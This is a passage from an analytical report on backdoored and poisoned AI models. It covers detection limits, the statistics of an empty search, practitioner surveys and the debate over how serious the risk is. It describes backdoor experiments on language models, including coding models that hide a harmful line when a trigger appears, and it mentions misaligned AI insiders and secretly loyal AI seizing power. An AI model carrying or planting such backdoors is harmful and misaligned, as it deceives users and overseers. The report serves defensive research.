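The proof holds even if the detector has unlimited computing power. For a layer that reduces n inputs to m outputs, any test flags backdoored models more often than honestly trained ones by at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the limit is ten percentage points. A test that weak could provide some evidence of a backdoor, but far too little to prove that someone planted one.

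The result has three conditions:

- The first layer must consist of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, and it must have fewer outputs than inputs.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input must produce small changes in the output, and large changes large ones.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

The first condition alone rules out ordinary language models. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 method that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use, and even models without a backdoor would need to contain scrambled programs.

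Poisoning data also limits what an attacker can hide. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model to recognise triggers only through labelled examples. If a model can learn the rule from those examples through ordinary training, a defender with equally many examples can learn it the same way, so the attacker can't implant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

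Defenders may still miss some backdoors made by poisoning, because somebody checking an unfamiliar model doesn't have the labelled examples of the trigger that Kaneko's defender has. But the result suggests that a provably hidden backdoor requires control over the training process or the weights, so it is available to a dishonest supplier but probably not to a stranger posting text online. Most attackers wouldn't need one anyway, since existing scanners miss many ordinary backdoors.

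### What finding nothing would prove

The value of an empty search depends on how many models it covered and how often the detector would have caught a backdoor. If a share p of all models have backdoors and the detector catches a share d of those, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen models is

(1 − p·d)^n

Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

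p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If a detector that catches half of all backdoors finds none in 50 models, the upper limit on the share of models with a backdoor is 3 / 25, or 12%.

| Models searched (n) | Share of backdoors detected (d) | 95% upper limit on backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 12% |
| 50 | 87% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6% |
| 3,273,389 | one in a million | 92% |
| 3,273,389 | 0 | No limit |

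The 87% comes from Microsoft's own tests, in which its scanner caught 41 of 47 backdoors, and real attackers' backdoors might be harder to find. The last two rows use the number of repositories in Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face, which didn't examine the weights, so d was essentially zero. Scanning another ten million files the same way wouldn't help, because d would still be essentially zero.

Setting a useful upper limit on the share of models with backdoors would require a large search. To show that fewer than one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, researchers using a detector that catches half of all backdoors would have to test 60,000 models and find no backdoors. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, they would also have to investigate about 600 false alarms. Nobody can calculate a limit from TrojAI's experiments on public models without knowing how many models were tested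 and the detectors' success rate.

The formula also treats all models alike. A backdoor in one model that millions of people use would matter more than a hundred in models that nobody downloads, so it would make sense to test the most popular models first. Testing the 300 most downloaded open-weight models and finding nothing wouldn't support an estimate for the whole hub, but it would cover a large share of what people run.

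### Explanations for the absence

There are at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once. They lead to different expectations about what investigators will find.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Few people have tried | Better scanners still find nothing, and criminals' captured tools and messages rarely mention backdoored weights |
| People tried and failed | Poisoned text turns up in training data, and models on hubs have triggers that barely work or that nobody ever used |
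| Some succeeded unnoticed | Better scanners find backdoors in models that are already in use |
| Someone found a backdoor and kept quiet | Companies withdraw or replace models without explanation, and the reason comes out later through leaks or lawsuits |
| People disagree about what counts | The facts of a case are public, but experts describe it differently |

The first explanation has the most direct support, at least for criminals. People who attack AI users have easier options than backdooring a model, and they used those options in the campaigns that defenders have uncovered. But this evidence comes from attacks that people noticed, and it is of little use for judging what governments do.

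Attackers may plausibly have tried and failed to plant backdoors from outside, because doing so takes many steps. Outsiders would see few signs of a failed attempt. Only the developer can search private training data for poisoned text, and it may not know what to look for. Failure is a less convincing explanation for the lack of confirmed cases in which the attacker trained the backdoor directly, since ProjectDiscovery and others made such backdoors work cheaply. An attacker who uploaded a backdoored model could still fail if nobody used it.

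A company that found a backdoor in a model running only on its own servers could replace the model without telling customers, and would have commercial reasons to do so. A backdoor in an open-weight model would be harder to keep secret, because anyone who had kept a copy could examine it. An intelligence agency might also keep a discovery secret so that it could watch the attacker. There is no public evidence that a company or agency has concealed such a discovery, but that doesn't rule it out, since successful concealment would leave no public evidence.

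Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, but these don't hide a clear case. Semgrep writes that what one user considers poisoning may be an "alignment problem" to another, meaning that a developer may deliberately train a model to avoid subjects that some users consider legitimate. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is a disputed case. Someone who doesn't require a backdoor to be intentional could call it one on the existing evidence.

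Successful attacks that nobody has noticed are the hardest to rule out. If ten backdoored models were in wide use, and each had a 5% chance that somebody would have discovered and published the backdoor by now, there would be a 60% chance of having heard of none (0.95^10). If the chance of discovery were 30%, that would fall to about 3% (0.7^10). Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, but it is probably low for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because ordinary use won't set it off and few people inspect the weights. It should be higher for one that steals passwords from thousands of users, since each theft gives someone a reason to investigate.

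## Practitioner surveys, literature reviews and the dispute over how much to worry

Surveys can show who could tamper with a company's training data and where its models come from, but not how many models have backdoors, because respondents have no reliable way to check. In the most detailed survey, from 2023, only 4.7% of AI practitioners described the kind of access that a standard backdoor attack needs, but almost half built on models that someone else had trained. Whether these figures are reassuring depends on how an attack is likely to happen, and researchers disagree about that.

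### What practitioners reported

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). They asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose data poisoning and four chose backdoored models. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, although the team gave the same paper as an example of both a supply-chain attack and a backdoored model.

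Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks, so the ranking probably reflects reputation more than experience. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that the chatbot Tay made poisoning famous, and one financial company mentioned Tay. One security analyst worried more about phishing and ordinary malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

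Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data, and published the results in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Most of their questions on AI projects were about access, such as whether outsiders could get at the training data or send inputs to the model, how much of the data came from public sources, and whether the team used existing models. They then compared the answers with what researchers had assumed in published attacks.

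In the standard attack, an outsider needs access to the training data to plant the backdoor and to the running model to send the trigger. Of the respondents, 71.6% said no outsider could access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. Only 4.7%, or about 13 people, said outsiders could reach both the data and the model's inputs.

But the 4.7% covers only direct access to the finished training set. Among respondents who kept that set closed, at least 42% had collected some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it before they collected it. And 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, which an attacker could backdoor without access to the respondents' data.

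Researchers had also assumed that attackers could alter a lot of training data. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training set. The table compares this with the share of training data that respondents took from public sources. About a fifth of the respondents skipped the question, and two of the figures are upper limits because the survey used different ranges.

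| Share of training data | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Respondents who took this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 0 | Under 30.3% |

Grosse and colleagues point out that the range researchers studied most is the least common in practice. This criticism is a little unfair, since an attack that needs 10% of the data could in principle also work on a company that takes half its data from public sources. The harder part would be for one attacker to control so much of the data the company collected. For language models, the 250-document experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

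The survey is now mainly of historical interest. More than half the respondents worked with data that had between 10 and 1,000 features per example, so their answers are a poor guide to how companies build large language models. Nobody checked the respondents' descriptions of their own systems, and they may not have known every way an attacker could get into them.

Newer surveys are either much smaller or much vaguer. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. However, the team ran six such comparisons, and neither of the two security results (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) would meet the threshold of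 about 0.008 set by a standard correction for six tests.

Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports a far more alarming figure. Of 3,001 security managers in the United States and Britain, 26% said their organisation had been a victim of data poisoning. Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, also called IO, which sells a security and privacy compliance platform. In its press release, IO describes poisoning as hackers corrupting training data to plant hidden backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate outcomes.

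If hundreds of organisations had found tampered training data, at least a few would probably have published the details. The managers would also have needed a way to tell an attack from ordinary bad data. Many may have counted suspicions, or hostile text that a chatbot had read but not been trained on. The survey is better evidence that managers are worried than that attackers have poisoned a quarter of companies' models.

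Worrying about security also doesn't imply knowing about the attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier interview study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24% had not heard of any of four common kinds of attack, including poisoning.

### How researchers test defences

Researchers who build defences have also often chosen convenient test conditions. *SoK* (2025), by Abad, Krček and colleagues, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. In 73% of the papers, researchers tested the defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

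The attacks were also old. BadNets was one of the two most common, and the newest of the five most common dated from 2021. Only nine of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" run this test, but by their own count 58% of the papers considered such an attacker. The count is more believable than the remark and suggests the field is less careless than the remark implies, though about two in five papers still left the test out.

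The team then ran more than 3,000 experiments of its own, with about 15 defences, five attacks and four network designs. On MNIST, a defence called PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% and cut the attack success rate to below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, PDB didn't finish in the ten hours allowed. Only Metasift worked well on that dataset, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset of medium difficulty, models protected by Metasift classified only about 12% of clean images correctly.

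These failures came partly from running every defence with its default settings, as the team acknowledges. Metasift might do much better if someone tuned it for CIFAR-100, but a buyer with an unfamiliar model would have to guess which settings to use. All the experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how well defences for language models would work, but they do give a good reason to distrust a defence that has worked only on small images.

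### The case that the threat is overrated

Few people who study backdoors call them harmless, but sceptics argue that researchers assume attackers have too many advantages. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) make this case for language models in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, writing that researchers seldom justify the assumption that an attacker can alter the training data. Developers filter the web text they collect, supervise the people who write and label later training data, and often keep all of it private. Customers who fine-tune a model tend to use small datasets, which they can check more carefully.

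The best answer to doubts about access is that some attackers already have it. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) consider employees and misaligned AI models the most capable threats because both can work directly on the training data and rewards. Outsiders could also use web comments, which Graf and colleagues estimated could carry poison into about 0.13% of crawled pages. They suggest, but did not test, that languages with little text online may be easier to target because the same number of comments would make up a larger share.

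Filtering may also miss data that looks harmless. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted the character's murderous goals from the first film instead. A filter that searched the training data for harmful goals would have found none. But the researchers chose all the fine-tuning data themselves, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the argument about cleaning than against the one about access.

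Hughes and colleagues separately object that simple methods of planting a backdoor often "fry" the model so badly that nobody would deploy it. In their full results, a 12-billion-parameter model trained to answer harmful requests after a trigger also answered 45% of them without it. Another model, trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%, which would soon expose the attacker.

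However, the same models' average scores on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of clean models' scores, so a company that looked only at the average might see nothing wrong. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and they left those for future work.

AISLE provides the best evidence that a backdoor can be precise. Each of its five altered models added the unwanted line to every Linux kernel fix and to none of 328 other fixes, so the true rate of false activations on similar tasks is probably below 1%. The models also still repaired the original bug every time. But AISLE reports no tests of whether the models had become easier to jailbreak or less truthful, the side effects that Hughes and colleagues found, so the two results may be compatible.

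He and colleagues also argue that later training stages weaken the effect of poisoned data. For example, training a model to give answers people prefer can overwrite what it learned from poisoned instructions. Some of Graf and colleagues' results support this. When they wrote their brand preferences as plain text without chat labels, instruction tuning removed practically all of the effect in their two largest models. One ended 0.1 points above its clean counterpart and the other 0.3 points below.

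Hu and colleagues' experiment, published 20 months after He and colleagues' paper, is the strongest reply. In the experiment, a malicious command survived clean post-training. Later training also doesn't help when the attacker is the last to train the model, as with a tampered model on a hub.

Finally, some writers make the threat look more established than it is. AISLE writes that it "has already happened in the wild" and cites PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. Vectra AI calls data poisoning "no longer theoretical", citing malware in a Hugging Face repository and a laboratory study of medical falsehoods. Neither example is a hostile backdoor in a model's weights. These weak examples don't disprove the claim, and better ones exist. The timdedid models were a real attempt to use a trigger against strangers, though the attacker put the trigger in the chat template, not the weights.

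### The case that it is underrated

Those who want backdoors to get more attention include security companies, policy researchers such as Banerjee and Aarne, and the managers of TrojAI. Their argument starts from the fact that tools for inspecting models are weak. A buyer can't rely on existing methods to recover a trigger, and Abad and colleagues' tests suggest that published success rates for image defences are too optimistic. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), participants said that keeping attackers from putting backdoored models into repositories was an open problem.

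A sceptic can answer that poor tools leave people ignorant of the risk but don't make it high. Companies can also limit an agent's permissions without finding the backdoor, although that does little against a coding model that writes subtle flaws into its code.

Planting a backdoor has also become cheap. AISLE spent about $30 on computing, and its quickest model took 14 minutes to train. But computing costs were never the main obstacle, and ordinary intrusion usually makes more money. Low costs matter more for attackers who aren't after money, such as a bored hobbyist or someone with a grudge.

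Another concern is that so many products depend on a few models. Participants at a government meeting, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), noted that public models with millions of downloads can still be vulnerable, and thought it would be valuable to know what data went into each one. Earlier, Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts assumed popular machine-learning toolkits were secure, and that some organisations expected their suppliers to deal with attacks.

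However, the large developers behind most popular models are attractive targets because of their size, but they are also difficult ones because they have more money for security and a reputation to lose. The argument is stronger for altered copies that individuals upload, which may have no security team behind them.

A backdoor may also do damage for months before anyone discovers it. AISLE's models wrote a correct repair that a reviewer might well approve, along with an extra line a few lines into a function, where it looked like a leftover from debugging. Replacing a coding model doesn't remove the flaws it has already written into other people's software, and finding those could take much longer than deleting the model. This weakens the usual reply that an attacker who waits risks losing the backdoor because users keep replacing their models.

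Several of the most prominent warnings come from companies that sell related products or services. AISLE ends its report by offering its own platform to organisations that want to run models in-house, and IO sells help with the kind of security management its survey covers. This is a reason to be careful with phrases such as "in the wild" and with survey figures that nobody can check, though not to reject AISLE's measurements, which others could repeat. Companies that host or sell models have an incentive to play the danger down.

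### Disagreements about facts and about rare disasters

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. If a large developer measured how much planted text got through its filters, He et al. and Graf et al. would no longer have to argue from public examples. Researchers could test AISLE's models for the side effects that Hughes et al. found. A survey that asked managers what they had found, and how they knew it was an attack, would be more useful than another estimate of the percentage who say they were attacked.

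Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Raff and colleagues multiplied the damage from poisoning by a probability of about zero and concluded that companies should spend their effort elsewhere. Forethought worries that someone could use secretly loyal AI systems to seize power, and even a tiny probability of a loss that large may justify action.

Suppose a precaution costs K a year and removes a share r of the risk. If p is the yearly chance of a disaster and D is the damage, the precaution pays for itself when

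p × r × D > K

A $1 million precaution that halves the risk of $10 billion in damage is worth buying if the probability of that damage, p, is above 1 in 5,000. But no one can tell whether the real probability is 1 in 500 or 1 in 500,000.

The lack of confirmed cases does little to settle the dispute. Even if every such disaster would have become public, a yearly chance of 28% would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing none in the nine years since BadNets (0.72^9). Ruling out a yearly chance close to 1 in 5,000 this way would take about 15,000 years without one.

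People therefore rely on judgement. Some give extra weight to irreversible disasters and would pay for precautions even if their best guess of p were well below the threshold. Others object that the same reasoning would justify spending on almost any imaginable disaster, while real attackers are stealing passwords today. A small business with a limited security budget has good reason to deal with password theft first. For a government that plans to let a model control weapons or a power grid, D is so much larger that the same uncertain p could justify extensive checking.
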